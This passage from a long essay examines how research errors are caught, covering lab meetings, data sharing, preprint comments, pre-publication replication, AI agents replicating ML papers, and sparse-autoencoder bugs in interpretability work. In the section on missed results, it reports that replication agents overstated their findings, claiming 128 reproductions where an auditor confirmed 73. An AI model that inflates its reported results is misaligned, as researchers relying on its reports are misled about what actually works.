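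This is a sensible way to treat a surprise. In interviews, the scientists said they suspected the method because they knew how often methods go wrong. Suspecting the method also protects against the mistake in Zollman's model, where a group gives up a good idea after one unlucky result. But the scientists were less suspicious of the other 194 results, which matched their predictions and usually led straight to the next planned experiment.

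Ines expected her training method to work, and it appeared to. If her group behaves like these biologists, it will spend the meeting planning what to do next. Dunbar also counted a result as unexpected when the effect was much larger than predicted, so a gain of 13 points might still prompt some discussion if she had predicted only two or three. In the immunology laboratory, four of the eight surprises of that kind led to new hypotheses. For Ines's group, a new hypothesis about why models can teach themselves so well would be worse than no discussion. The Marin team's leak shows the same asymmetry in what gets investigated, because the team looked into a score that seemed too low.

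Dunbar also found that scientists' response to a surprise depended on when it came. Late in a project, they paid attention to any unexpected result. Early on, they paid attention to results that contradicted a central assumption of their field, but ignored those that contradicted only an auxiliary assumption, one they had made to get the experiment working. Many bugs first show up as small surprises of this second kind. Suppose Ines had noticed in week 2 that filtering had not changed the size of her training set. This contradicts no theory of language models, so she could easily have put off looking into it. Early sharing gives colleagues a chance to see such a sign when acting on it takes the least work, though they may be less inclined to act on it then than they would be later.

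In a second study, Fugelsang and colleagues gave 32 people, described as students, a theory about whether a red pill makes patients happy, then showed them results from 40 patients. When the theory made an effect plausible, participants rated the pill as a cause 2.03 points higher on a five-point scale if the data were strong than if they were weak. When the theory made an effect implausible, the difference was only 1.27 points. Participants relied less on the theory as they saw more patients. Half-finished results usually come with little data, so colleagues are likely to judge them partly by how plausible they seem.

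### Why the recordings give no error rate

Nobody established which of the 11 conclusions were wrong, so the seven that changed don't give an error-detection rate of 64%. The seven could include correct conclusions that colleagues persuaded a presenter to discard, and the one conclusion that the group broadened may have become an overclaim. Dunbar wanted to know how scientists create new ideas, so he didn't need to determine whether each change was an improvement.

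The 196 results that scientists blamed on the method aren't a count of bugs either. The scientists followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 70 did not recur. Some of the 70 must have been errors, but others may have been due to chance, and some of the follow-up experiments used a modified method. The scientists did not follow up the other 69 unexpected results. The study also doesn't show how many of the 194 expected results were wrong, which is where an error like Ines's would be hidden.

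Every laboratory Dunbar recorded held weekly meetings, so there was no comparison group, and the recordings don't show what presenters would have worked out alone. In the software inspection experiments, people who reread the material alone found at least as many faults as those who met. The laboratories were also among the most successful in their field, and Dunbar chose them from six whose leaders were internationally known.

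The recordings have one advantage over surveys in that they don't depend on memory. At one meeting in the immunology laboratory, a postdoctoral researcher reported that immune cells thought to attack only the heart had also entered the joints, and that cells thought to attack only the joints had entered the heart. The head of the laboratory asked how this could happen and, when the postdoc didn't know, asked what the two kinds of cell had in common. Over the next few minutes the group gave up the assumption that a single mechanism both lets a cell into an organ and starts the disease there. They proposed two separate mechanisms instead, and everyone present recognised this as a discovery.

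One week, one month, three months and nine months after the discovery, Dunbar asked the postdoc how it had come about. The postdoc never recalled that the group had reasoned it out together. If people forget their colleagues' part in a discovery within a week, they probably also forget who noticed a bug. Laboratories' own accounts may therefore give colleagues and outside readers too little credit. This may be true of the accounts in which Marin credits no outsider with finding its faults.

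### Shared analysis and reporting errors

One way to estimate how often real papers contain errors is to count the errors visible on the page. Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend mainly on the amount of data) and a p-value. The first two determine the third, so anyone can recalculate the p-value. One published article gave F(1, 20) = 0.54 with p < .03, although the correct p-value is .47.

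Veldkamp, Nuijten and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, asked whether papers contain fewer reporting errors when more than one author works on the analysis, which they call co-piloting, after the practice in aviation. They ran statcheck, a program that extracts and recalculates p-values, on 697 articles published in six leading psychology journals in 2012. It could read 8,105 results in 430 of the articles. In 63% of those 430 articles, at least one p-value was inconsistent with the numbers reported beside it, and in 20% an inconsistency may have changed whether a result counted as statistically significant.

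Veldkamp and colleagues also surveyed the authors and received answers about 346 articles. Nearly all had several authors, but in only 40% had more than one person worked on the statistical analysis. In 55%, someone other than the writer had checked the results in the manuscript. In 79%, at least two people had access to the data when the authors submitted the paper, though the second person may not have looked at it.

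Veldkamp and colleagues had publicly recorded their prediction that shared work would be associated with fewer errors. They tested six kinds of sharing, including joint analysis, manuscript checking and data access, using the 210 articles that had both survey answers and readable statistics. They found no difference in error rates for any of the six.

They give several reasons why a real benefit might not have shown up. Teams may share the work mainly when an analysis is difficult, and difficult analyses probably produce more errors, which could cancel out the benefit of sharing. Some respondents may have overstated how much their co-authors did. Authors who worried about their p-values may have avoided the survey, and a given p-value was somewhat more likely to be wrong in articles whose authors didn't reply. The final sample was also smaller than they had hoped.

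Even if perfectly executed, this study would be weak evidence about live scrutiny. It counted an analysis as shared if two people took part, whether or not the second repeated anything, and it didn't record when they looked at the results. Many of the errors it measured are slips in copying or rounding numbers, which can enter a manuscript after the last laboratory meeting. Statcheck also passes any p-value that matches the numbers reported beside it, even if the data are contaminated. A group that caught every leaked test set at its weekly meetings could therefore have the same error count as a group that caught none. The result does suggest that naming more people as responsible for an analysis achieves little by itself.

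### Willingness to share data

An earlier study seemed to show that openness and accuracy go together. In 2005 a team led by Jelte Wicherts asked psychologists for the data behind papers published the year before. In *Willingness to Share Research Data*, Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011) checked 1,148 results reported as significant in 49 of those papers. The psychologists had shared at least some data for 21 of the papers and none for the other 28.

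Wicherts and colleagues found 49 inconsistent p-values, 36 of them in papers whose authors had not shared their data. Inconsistent p-values made up about 6% of the results in those papers, compared with 2% in the others. In seven papers, at least one result reported as significant was not significant when recalculated, and none of those seven teams had shared their data.

But sharing can't have prevented these errors, because the request for data came after the papers were in print. All the authors had also signed a statement promising to share, so those who later refused had been under the same formal obligation while writing. Wicherts and colleagues set out to test another explanation for the link, that authors who knew or suspected their results were shaky may have kept the data back. They also suggest that careful researchers both keep their data in good order and copy their numbers correctly.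 A researcher without tidy files has to reconstruct what each column means before answering a request. Twelve of the 28 who shared nothing had promised to send the data later, and they commonly explained that it wasn't readily available or that they first had to write a guide to it.

If AI research groups that post early notes turn out to publish fewer errors, it may be because careful people are more comfortable showing their work, rather than because posting notes helps catch errors.

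The link between sharing data on request and statistical consistency errors has not held up well. In *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023) repeated the original calculations and got the same answers. They then tried 32 reasonable versions of the main analysis, and the result remained significant in 24. They also applied the original analysis to a larger set of papers from 2012, whose authors another team had asked for data.

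| | Wicherts and colleagues | Claesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 49 | 286 |
| Results checked | 1,148 | 3,175 |
| Inconsistent p-values | 49 (4%) | 197 (6%) |
| Estimated difference in errors when authors shared data | 56% fewer | 17% fewer, not significant |
| Papers with an error affecting significance, data shared | 0 of 21 | 7 of 108 |
| Papers with an error affecting significance, data not shared | 7 of 28 | 14 of 178 |

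The larger study is compatible with anything from 47% fewer errors to 31% more, so it doesn't rule out a modest link, but it makes the original estimate look too high. Claesen and colleagues also describe three studies by Nuijten and others that compared journals with different data policies, and papers with and without open data, and found no convincing link. They accept that the disagreement between the two main studies might be partly due to differences such as the journals covered and the use of statcheck instead of checking by hand. Still, the 2011 evidence that openness reduces errors comes from a small study that larger ones have failed to confirm.

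### The mistakes researchers remember

Inconsistent p-values are a small part of what can go wrong. For *The Role of Human Fallibility in Psychological Research*, Kovacs, Hoekstra and Aczel (2021) asked psychologists about any data-handling mistakes their teams had made in the previous five years. They sent the survey to more than 16,000 authors. About 5% started it, and the results come from 488 people.

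Most respondents (79%) said that mistakes were rare or occurred in only some of their projects. The most frequent mistakes they described were most often unclear names or definitions of data (86 of 506 descriptions), confusion between versions of a file (62) and wrong processing or analysis (47). The most serious mistakes were most often wrong processing or analysis (32 of 280 descriptions), followed by errors in coding the data (26) and lost data or materials (26).

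These are dull errors, and early sharing could catch several of them. A column called "score2" may make sense to the person who created it and cause trouble only when somebody else has to use it. A colleague will notice the unclear name at once if they ask for the file in week 2, but not if they see only a plot.

Respondents blamed 43% of the most frequent mistakes on poor preparation or management of the project, including bad planning, missing standards and miscommunication. They blamed another 29% on personal difficulties such as carelessness, inattention and overconfidence. For the most serious mistakes, they blamed personal difficulties 37% of the time. Respondents were explaining their own team's mistakes, often years later, so these percentages reflect what they believe went wrong. A weekly meeting might reduce miscommunication, but it seems less likely to stop a tired person from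 overwriting a file.

The usual consequence was lost time, which respondents named for 67% of the most frequent mistakes and 46% of the most serious. Few mentioned a wrong conclusion. Kovacs and colleagues assume this is because the teams found these mistakes before publication. That is probably right, but it also means that a team that never looks for errors will report very few, even if it answers truthfully. About 22% of respondents said the most serious mistake had major or extreme consequences, such as repeating the whole data collection or abandoning the project.

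The response rate was 5%, so the sample may also be unrepresentative. People who had made a memorable mistake may have been more willing to take part, or less willing because they were embarrassed.

Kovacs and colleagues list co-piloting, in which a second person repeats an analysis, among the remedies for wrong analyses and programming errors. They cite Veldkamp and colleagues, who found no benefit from it in their own data. The advice may still be good, because the second person could catch mistakes that statcheck can't detect, but the evidence for it has to come from other sources.

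The survey had no questions about who noticed each mistake or how long that took. The example of Dunbar's postdoc suggests that people would have trouble remembering who noticed a mistake, so a laboratory would do better to record both facts on the day the mistake is found.

### Who shares early, and the fear of being scooped

Jerry Thursby, Carolin Haeussler and colleagues surveyed researchers in different fields for *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (2018) and found that most disclose results before publication. The main reasons for doing so included getting feedback, getting credit and attracting collaborators.

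However, most of this disclosure happens later than it would in a weekly meeting. According to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*, only about 6% of researchers share early ideas before they are sure that the results are valid. Much of the disclosure therefore concerns results that researchers already believe and may have built several experiments on.

Only about 40% of computer scientists and 55% of engineers reported sharing. The figure for computer scientists, which may surprise readers used to seeing many machine learning preprints, is a poor guide to AI research now because it covers the whole discipline and is at least eight years old. Thursby and colleagues found that about 70% of the variation between fields was related to researchers' beliefs about norms, competition and commercial interests. All three have probably changed a good deal in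 AI since 2018.

Some researchers share early to warn competitors off a problem. This motive works against error-catching because it gives them a reason to overclaim. A confident claim is more likely to deter competitors than a tentative plot with a list of doubts.

Other researchers keep quiet because they fear being scooped, meaning that a competitor publishes the same finding first. Physics World reports that the researchers who share least worry most about this. It is plausible that the worry causes the silence, but the survey can't show that it does, since people in secretive fields may also learn to worry. Someone who fears competitors may also share a result but leave out the details others would need to repeat it, which are often the same details a reader would need to find a bug.

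Competition may also make the results themselves worse. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* reports an experiment in which players gathered less evidence when they had to compete to be first. If the same happens in laboratories, fear of being scooped both reduces the evidence behind a result and keeps other people from examining it.

It is less clear that early sharing leads to being scooped. *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* finds no evidence that scooping is more common with preprints (papers posted publicly before review) than with journal articles. It cites a 2019 survey of people who had posted on bioRxiv, a biology preprint site, in which only 0.7% said the preprint had kept them from publishing in the journal they wanted. This is somewhat reassuring, but the question wasn't specific to scooping, and the people with the most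 to fear from it may never have posted a preprint.

A public post can even protect its author's claim to an idea, because it is dated. In interviews for *Preprints and Scholarly Communication*, participants often described preprints as a way to prove that an idea was theirs. A few worried instead that competitors would steal work from a preprint in fields where people don't cite preprints. A complete preprint offers more protection than a single plot, which a competitor can turn into a finished paper while the original group is still running controls.

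Groups that fear each other as competitors may be able to help each other. The preprinting guide describes how Josh Hardy, a researcher, saw a preprint from another group working on the same subject and contacted them. The groups coordinated their papers, which appeared in the same journal. When two teams reach a result separately, each can check the other's work with almost no extra effort because both have already done the research. If they hide their projects from each other until publication, they find out too late to compare results before publishing.

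Surveys of fields close to machine learning suggest that priority matters there too. *Motivations, concerns and selection biases when posting preprints* summarises a survey of 623 people by the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose members study language with computers. Of those who had posted preprints, 80% wanted to publicise their research as soon as they thought it was ready, and 70% wanted to put a date on their ideas. In a similar survey of 159 information retrieval researchers, the figures were 67% and 81%. Feedback was not among the top two motives in either survey. The word "ready" also implies that the author has stopped expecting to find anything wrong.

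Among the computational linguists who had not posted a preprint, 59% said that they wanted to preserve double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Posting a result publicly lets more people check it, but can weaken blind review, because a reviewer who has already seen the result on a famous laboratory's site may judge it less independently. Sharing within a group avoids this problem and most of the risk of being scooped, which may be one reason weekly meetings are much more common than public notes.

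### Comments on preprints

Posting work publicly may draw few detailed reviews from strangers. *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* (Malički, Costello and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,983 biology preprints that had each received exactly one comment on the site. The preprints' own authors wrote 31% of these comments. Of the remaining 1,366, only 168 (12%) were full reviews of the kind a journal would commission, and the others most often contained praise.

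*Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* reports more encouraging results. It covers 1,482 comments on 1,026 preprints, some of them from medRxiv, a similar site for medicine. The preprints' own authors wrote 165 of the comments. Of the 1,317 comments from other people, 694 (53%) contained a criticism, correction or suggestion, mostly about the methods or the interpretation of the results. The comments averaged 99 words, compared with 477 for a published peer review.

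The two studies don't contradict each other, because a comment can be useful without being a full review. Pointing out that a paper used the wrong control helps more than a page of requests for citations. But both studies looked at preprints that had already received comments, so their percentages don't show how likely a new preprint is to attract criticism. They also missed comments that readers sent by email or posted elsewhere. For example, Marin received many private messages about its loss spikes, which a study of public comments would not have counted.

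Neither kind of count shows whether the criticism was correct or useful. The second study did not compare later versions of the preprints to see whether the authors had changed anything. This would be fairly easy, since preprint sites keep old versions with their dates. The comparison could show how many days passed between the first post, the first correct objection and the fix, and how much longer a journal's reviewers took to raise the same point.

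Such comments could help Ines with the overclaim in her abstract, since a stranger has no reason to spare her feelings. But to find the leak, the stranger would need her training data and would have to spend an afternoon checking her files.

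## Replication before publication

A colleague who replicates an experiment before publication can inspect the training data, which an outsider usually can't. How many errors the colleague finds depends on how much of the original work they reuse.

### Reruns, rewrites and new data

Running Ines's code again takes an hour of his time and four days on the machines. If he keeps the same random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in training, he should get 71% or very close to it. That only confirms that the saved code produces the plot, but it is worth checking because a setting typed in by hand can make a result impossible to recover. With a new seed, he also learns whether the result is stable. Ines picked the best of twenty saved copies of the model. If he scores the copy from the same point in his own run and gets 67%, some of her gain was probably luck.

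On 500 problems, a score near 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. If all twenty copies were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be almost 4 points too high on average. Copies from one training run tend to solve the same problems, so the real excess is probably smaller.

A rerun repeats the leak too, so he also needs to write his own filter and compare how many problems each version removes. Comparing only the final accuracies would show that the programs disagreed but not which one was wrong, since a program written in a hurry to check another may well be the faulty one.

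A rewrite still can't show whether Ines's abstract is too broad. To test that, he could train a model from another company and score it on competition problems published after that model came out. If it gains only one point, Ines would have to narrow "language models can teach themselves to reason" to a claim about one model. The new problems would also expose any leak of test problems into her base model's training data, which her own filters couldn't remove.

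### Ten unpublished findings in 25 laboratories

Psychologists have tried replication before publication on a much larger scale. In *The pipeline project* (Schweinsberg, Madan et al., 2016), 25 research groups repeated the studies behind ten unpublished findings about moral judgement. The ten were all the findings on the subject that Eric Uhlmann, the project's co-leader, and his collaborators had in progress in August 2014. Each group repeated between three and ten of the studies. The largest original study had 265 participants, while the replications of each finding had between 1,542 and 3,647 in total.

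Six of the ten findings held up on every criterion, a seventh held up with a smaller effect than in the original study, and two failed to replicate. The remaining finding was that people think worse of a customer who leaves the whole tip in pennies than of one who leaves less money in notes. It held up in the United States but not consistently elsewhere, and it reversed in the Netherlands.

In both failed replications, the original study had found no difference. In one original study, people judged a company that ignored an accusation about as harshly as a company found guilty. In the much larger replication, they judged the silent company more harshly. AI researchers could easily make the same mistake when they drop a method because one small run showed no improvement. Such a run needs repeating as much as one that shows a 13-point gain, and wrongly dropping a method is the more dangerous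 error in Zollman's model.

The project caught these problems before publication, when the original team could still change its claims. But it was better suited to catching unstable results and narrow claims than to catching bugs, because the groups tested different participants with the same materials. The coordinators programmed the questionnaires, checked them for errors and sent links to the other groups, so any mistake they missed would have reached nearly every laboratory.

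Individual laboratories often failed to find effects that were clear in the combined data. If Ines sends her method to one outside group and the group sees no gain, she has reason to investigate but not yet to withdraw the result.

The success rate is weak evidence about whether early replication improves research. Uhlmann's team volunteered its own findings and invited laboratories it thought suitable. The replicators became co-authors, so they may have hoped for a positive result, although the project registered its analysis plan before all but one site collected data. The project also had no comparison group. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49.3% of 164 published papers replicated, but those papers covered many subjects, and the moral judgement studies were unusually easy to repeat.

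Organising the project took a lot of work. Schweinsberg and Uhlmann told Retraction Watch that the coordinators spoke every week and wrote to each team every month, and that enthusiasm made the project possible on a limited budget. Schweinsberg and colleagues don't expect anyone to do this for every paper. They suggest saving it for findings likely to be influential, or having two groups repeat each other's studies. AI laboratories could do the same. Several have already repeated and extended work on circuit tracing, a way of following a model's internal computations, but they did so after publication.

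### A retracted study of good practice

Four laboratories seemed to have shown how well such exchanges can work. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2024, first published online in November 2023), Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues described how the laboratories made 16 new discoveries and repeated each other's experiments, using large samples, preregistration and open methods. They reported that 86% of the replications gave a statistically significant result in the expected direction, and credited these practices for the high rate.

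*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), the journal had spent more than seven months investigating a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the concerns in the retraction notice:

- The paper was not transparent about the hypotheses and predictions that the overall study was designed to test, and it misstated them.
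- The authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the paper said they had.
- They chose outcome measures and analyses when they already knew the data.
- They did not fully report their data and analyses.

The authors agreed to the retraction because the paper had wrongly described the whole study as preregistered. They disagreed with the other concerns.

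The retracted paper should no longer count as evidence that good practice produces high replicability. Even without the retraction, it would have been weak evidence, since all four laboratories followed the same practices and there was no comparison group. The retraction doesn't show that the 16 discoveries are false, and none of the concerns is about invented data.

The case also shows a limit of replication. Each laboratory checked the others' experiments, but the disputed claim concerned all the experiments together, and repeating them one by one couldn't test how the authors summarised them. The authors had a reputation for careful methods, but someone still needed to compare the paper with the original plans. Ines made a similar choice about what to report when she picked her best saved copy after seeing the scores. If she had written a dated note before training, stating which copy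 she would report, a colleague could have checked her choice in a minute.

### Seventy analyses of one dataset

A second person can also analyse the same data independently. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people making decisions about gains and losses. Each team had up to 100 days to say whether the scans supported nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a particular region rose with the size of a possible gain. The teams could use their normal methods, and no two analysed the data in the same way.

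For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. For three others, about 6% did, and for the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. If a share p of teams reports a significant result, two teams picked at random disagree with probability of about 2p(1 − p). On those last five hypotheses, a second team would therefore have contradicted the first between about a third and almost half of the time, while rerunning the first team's code would have shown no disagreement.

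Some of the disagreement came from errors. Each team also submitted a map of the effect's strength across the brain, before applying any cutoff for significance. For two hypotheses that used the same map, most teams' maps looked alike, but seven teams' maps were nearly the reverse of the others. Four of the seven used statistical models that failed to separate the effect of the gain from the brain's general response to the task. Two more included variables that overlapped with the gain and changed what the result meant. A team working alone would have had little reason to suspect these problems, because the software ran normally and produced a plausible map.

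Other disagreements are harder to call errors. Teams with very similar maps still gave different yes-or-no answers, and nobody knows the correct answer for this dataset. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) argue in *One data set, many analysts* that three avoidable pitfalls contributed to the variation in studies of this kind. If they are right, better analysis would remove part of that variation.

Researchers also predicted the disagreement poorly. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues let them bet on how many teams would report a significant result for each hypothesis. Both team members and outside researchers expected too many significant results, and team members tended to bet in line with their own findings. Ines would probably also overestimate how many analysts would agree with her, so her confidence is a poor reason to skip a second analysis.

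AI groups should compare detailed outputs as well as conclusions. If Ines and a colleague each calculate her model's score, they should compare their marks on all 500 problems. Their scoring programs could both report 71% while disagreeing about dozens of individual answers, and they could look for errors by checking those answers.

### How well AI agents repeat AI experiments

Rewriting an experiment can take a colleague a week or more of work, so it would help if an AI agent could do it. Agents can already do the easier job of running released code that works. *RECLAIM* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark for this task, as effectively saturated.

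Writing a paper's code from scratch is much harder. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 papers from ICML, a large machine learning conference, without seeing the original code. The papers' authors helped break them down into 8,316 requirements, such as implementing a particular method or matching a particular result. In the main test, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned an average of 21.0% of the available credit. People who had a doctorate in machine learning, or were studying for one, also attempted a few of the papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts earned 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

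The human score is far below 100% partly because 48 hours isn't long enough to replicate a whole paper. Starace and colleagues found that the original code was often incomplete or contained bugs, so it would not score 100% either.

Later agents have done better at lower cost. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on the same 20 papers and also introduced a team of agents that keeps its plans, results and diagnoses in shared files. RECLAIM took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and gave each agent one central result to reproduce, along with whatever the authors had released.

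| Test | Best result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, 2025 | 21.0% of the credit | About $400 per attempt with o1, plus $66 for grading |
| PaperBench, Codex with GPT-5.5, 2026 | 29.5% of the credit | $33 per paper |
| PaperBench, Chen and colleagues' team of agents, 2026 | 33.7% of the credit | $12 per paper |
| RECLAIM, with code, data and trained models | 41% of papers | $12 per run on average, over all RECLAIM tests |
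| RECLAIM, with code but no trained models | 27% of papers | As above |
| RECLAIM, without code | 15% of papers | As above |

The PaperBench percentages include partial credit, while those from RECLAIM count whole results, so they can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues also graded with a newer model than Starace and colleagues did. For comparison with people, RECLAIM cites an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without their authors' code.

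These figures probably understate what agents can do now. RECLAIM left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and stronger models have appeared since Chen and colleagues ran their tests. Training for the task helps too. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a fairly small model trained on replication did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not trained on.

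Unsuccessful attempts in RECLAIM used an average of 29% of their computing allowance, so most did not fail for lack of computing power. In 63 of 400 attempts, the main problem was that the agent rewrote the method but never checked any part of it against a number in the paper. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually made such a check before starting a long run, and human replicators could do the same.

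### Missed results and false alarms

An agent's failure to replicate a result is only weak evidence that the result is wrong. Suppose Ines's group gives a result an 80% chance of being correct, and an agent working only from a description reproduces 15% of correct results and 2% of wrong ones. A failed replication lowers the chance that the result is correct only to 78%, while a successful one raises it to 97%.

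The 2% is a guess that is reasonable only if the agent writes its own code and prepares its own data. If it only reruns Ines's script on her data, success should not make the group more confident that she has avoided a leak.

Someone also has to check whether the agent succeeded, because agents often overstate their findings. In RECLAIM, they claimed 128 reproductions, but an AI auditor that examined their logs and outputs confirmed only 73. One of the four agents understated its results, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. The auditor can be wrong too, although its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but its result was too far from the published number. No person had repeated these experiments on the same machines, so the mismatch could be due to the agent, chance, the hardware or an error in the paper.

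Agents can also disagree with each other about the same paper. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, helped organise a 19-day challenge in 2026 in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers accepted at ICML. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, participants fully reproduced 266 of 2,226 papers (12%), and an automated judge marked at least one claim as falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. A contested claim may therefore be a false alarm, especially where the authors had not released everything or the participants could run only a smaller test.

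Reading the code may produce fewer false alarms than trying to repeat the whole experiment. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built an agent called AuditOwl that compares a paper's claims with its code. It raised 609 discrepancies in 87 papers and wrote small programs to check about half of them. Eleven machine learning researchers examined 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. People who examined errors flagged by Bianchi and colleagues' checker, which reads only the paper, judged about 17% to be false alarms.

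Many of AuditOwl's findings concern missing code or a mismatch between the paper and the program, but it also found bugs and serious errors of method. These findings are closer to what Ines needs, since her filter doesn't do what her description says. AuditOwl's low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many errors it missed. Measuring that would require planted errors.

### Use before release

There is little public evidence that laboratories use agents to repeat their own results before release. RECLAIM cites reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that agents increasingly run their experiments while researchers judge which results to trust. But an agent that runs the original experiment doesn't provide an independent check of it. Iversen and colleagues intend AuditOwl for authors as well as reviewers, but they tested it on published papers. The ICML challenge also took place after the conference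 had accepted the papers.

Replication should be easier for an agent inside a research group than these tests suggest. Starace and colleagues had to get clarifications from the original authors because the papers left out necessary details, while Ines can answer a question the same day. Her group could first give the agent only her description, so that it doesn't copy her filter, and then let it compare its intermediate numbers with hers.

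Repeating the full experiment could still be expensive. If Ines's four-day run used eight processors, it took 768 processor-hours, which would cost $1,536 at the $2 an hour that RECLAIM assumes. The agent's fee would be small by comparison. It would be cheaper to have the agent rewrite only the filter and the scoring program, since neither requires retraining the model. The agent could do this in week 2, before Ines starts her next experiment on the same data.

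## Cases from interpretability research

Interpretability researchers often rewrite each other's methods within weeks of hearing about them. Several groups also post notes as they work, so readers can often tell when an error appeared, who noticed it and who had used the result by then.

### An anomaly in a replication

In October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used SAEs to find understandable features in a very small language model. It reported that most features in very wide SAEs hardly ever fire and have no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda soon repeated the work with his own code and found that about 60% of his features formed a similar group.

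Each SAE feature has encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and decoder weights, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. Nanda also noticed that the rare features' decoder weights looked random but, oddly, their encoder weights nearly all pointed in one direction. A second SAE, trained from a different random starting point, had almost the same direction. He tried several ways to interpret this direction, mostly without success.

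A reader of Nanda's post suggested that these were useless features on their way to never firing, because each time a useless feature fires, training pushes it to stop. Nanda found this persuasive, especially the idea that features learning to fire as rarely as possible could end up alike.

In February 2024, Anthropic gave a fuller explanation along the same lines. A few neurons in the language model are weakly active across all the data. The SAE subtracted a constant from its input, which left these neurons with a steady nonzero value that the encoder could use to suppress a feature. Unused features had almost all their encoder weight on these neurons, so their encoder vectors pointed in the same direction. Anthropic confirmed some implications of this explanation on larger models and concluded that the cluster was a side effect of the penalty that keeps most features inactive.

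An outsider found the anomaly, a reader supplied part of the explanation, and the original team completed the explanation about four months after the paper. Nanda had built little on the anomaly by then. He had tried to prevent a new SAE from using the shared direction, but it developed its own cluster with a different shared direction. If he had announced the direction as a discovery about how language models represent ideas, further runs would have seemed to confirm the claim, because they all used the same training method.

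### Ghost grads from January to March 2024

A feature that never fires is called dead. An SAE sets a feature's strength to w·x + b when that value is positive and to zero otherwise, where x is the model's activity and w and b are the feature's encoder weights and bias. Small changes to a dead feature's w and b leave its strength at zero, so training gets no signal about which change would help. The usual remedy was resampling, which periodically resets dead features to represent examples that the SAE reconstructs badly.

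In its January 2024 update, Anthropic described a new method, ghost grads, which it said "works significantly better". It adds a term to the training loss in four steps:

1. Reconstruct the input as usual and compute the error that remains, r.
2. Run only the dead features, replacing the usual rule with e^(w·x + b). This is always positive and always changes when w or b changes, so training can adjust the feature.
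3. Scale the combined output of the dead features to half the length of r, and measure the squared distance between the two.
4. Rescale that number to match the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

Ghost grads push dead features to fire more and to describe what the live features missed. Anthropic reported that SAEs trained this way had very few dead features, often none, and did at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live features. The method roughly doubled the computation, but Anthropic thought this was often worthwhile because more than half the features in a very large SAE could be dead even with resampling.

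In February, Anthropic reported that a bug had made its program mark every feature as dead for a fixed number of steps at the start of training, so the program had applied ghost grads to all of them. Removing the bug made the training loss worse. The February note also narrowed the January claim. Ghost grads had been a big improvement on one-layer models, but early experiments on larger models showed little difference, and the team didn't understand well when or why the method helped.

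In March, Anthropic withdrew its recommendation of ghost grads. After it made other changes to its training, including bug fixes, ghost grads and several other earlier improvements no longer gave a meaningful gain. It held back the details of the changes until it had checked them further, so outside groups knew that Anthropic no longer saw a benefit from ghost grads but didn't know what had replaced them.

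Anthropic found the bug in about a month and withdrew the claim in about two. It also added a notice to the January and February notes linking to the March note, so anyone who opens the original claim can see that the team withdrew it.

The February correction also meant that the January note had described a different method from the one Anthropic had run. Anyone who followed the published steps would have applied ghost grads only to dead features and, judging by Anthropic's own comparison, would probably have got worse results. A colleague might have exposed the difference before January by writing new code from the description and comparing its loss with that of the original code.

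### Outside adoption and further bugs

Other researchers adopted ghost grads almost immediately. Joseph Bloom released 12 SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model that many interpretability researchers study, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* on 2 February 2024. He had learned of ghost grads the week before. His training time per SAE had fallen from 20 hours to three, and he listed ghost grads first among the reasons.

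By the next day, someone had pointed out a bug in Bloom's version of ghost grads. His code applied the usual rule before the exponential. The usual rule gives zero for a dead feature whatever its score, so the exponential always gave 1, and training still couldn't change when the feature fired. Bloom tested the changes separately and found that some layers had few dead features mainly because he had also halved the number of features. The SAEs were still quite good, but he had credited the wrong cause. With the bug fixed, ghost grads did reduce the number of dead features.

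Nanda and another experienced researcher, Arthur Conmy, had mentored the project and given feedback, but the bug went unnoticed until Bloom published the code and another reader found it overnight. This is a clear example of public sharing catching a bug early, and it worked because Bloom had released the code with his tables.

In the comments, Sam Marks evaluated two of the SAEs with his own program and found that replacing GPT-2's real activity with their reconstructions made the model's predictions much worse than Bloom had reported. Marks thought the bug was as likely to be his as Bloom's. Bloom ran more tests and suspected that Marks was reading the wrong part of the model or using different data. Logan Riggs found the cause. Bloom had trained and tested his SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, and they performed worse on longer ones. When Marks limited his test to 128 tokens, he got Bloom's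 results.

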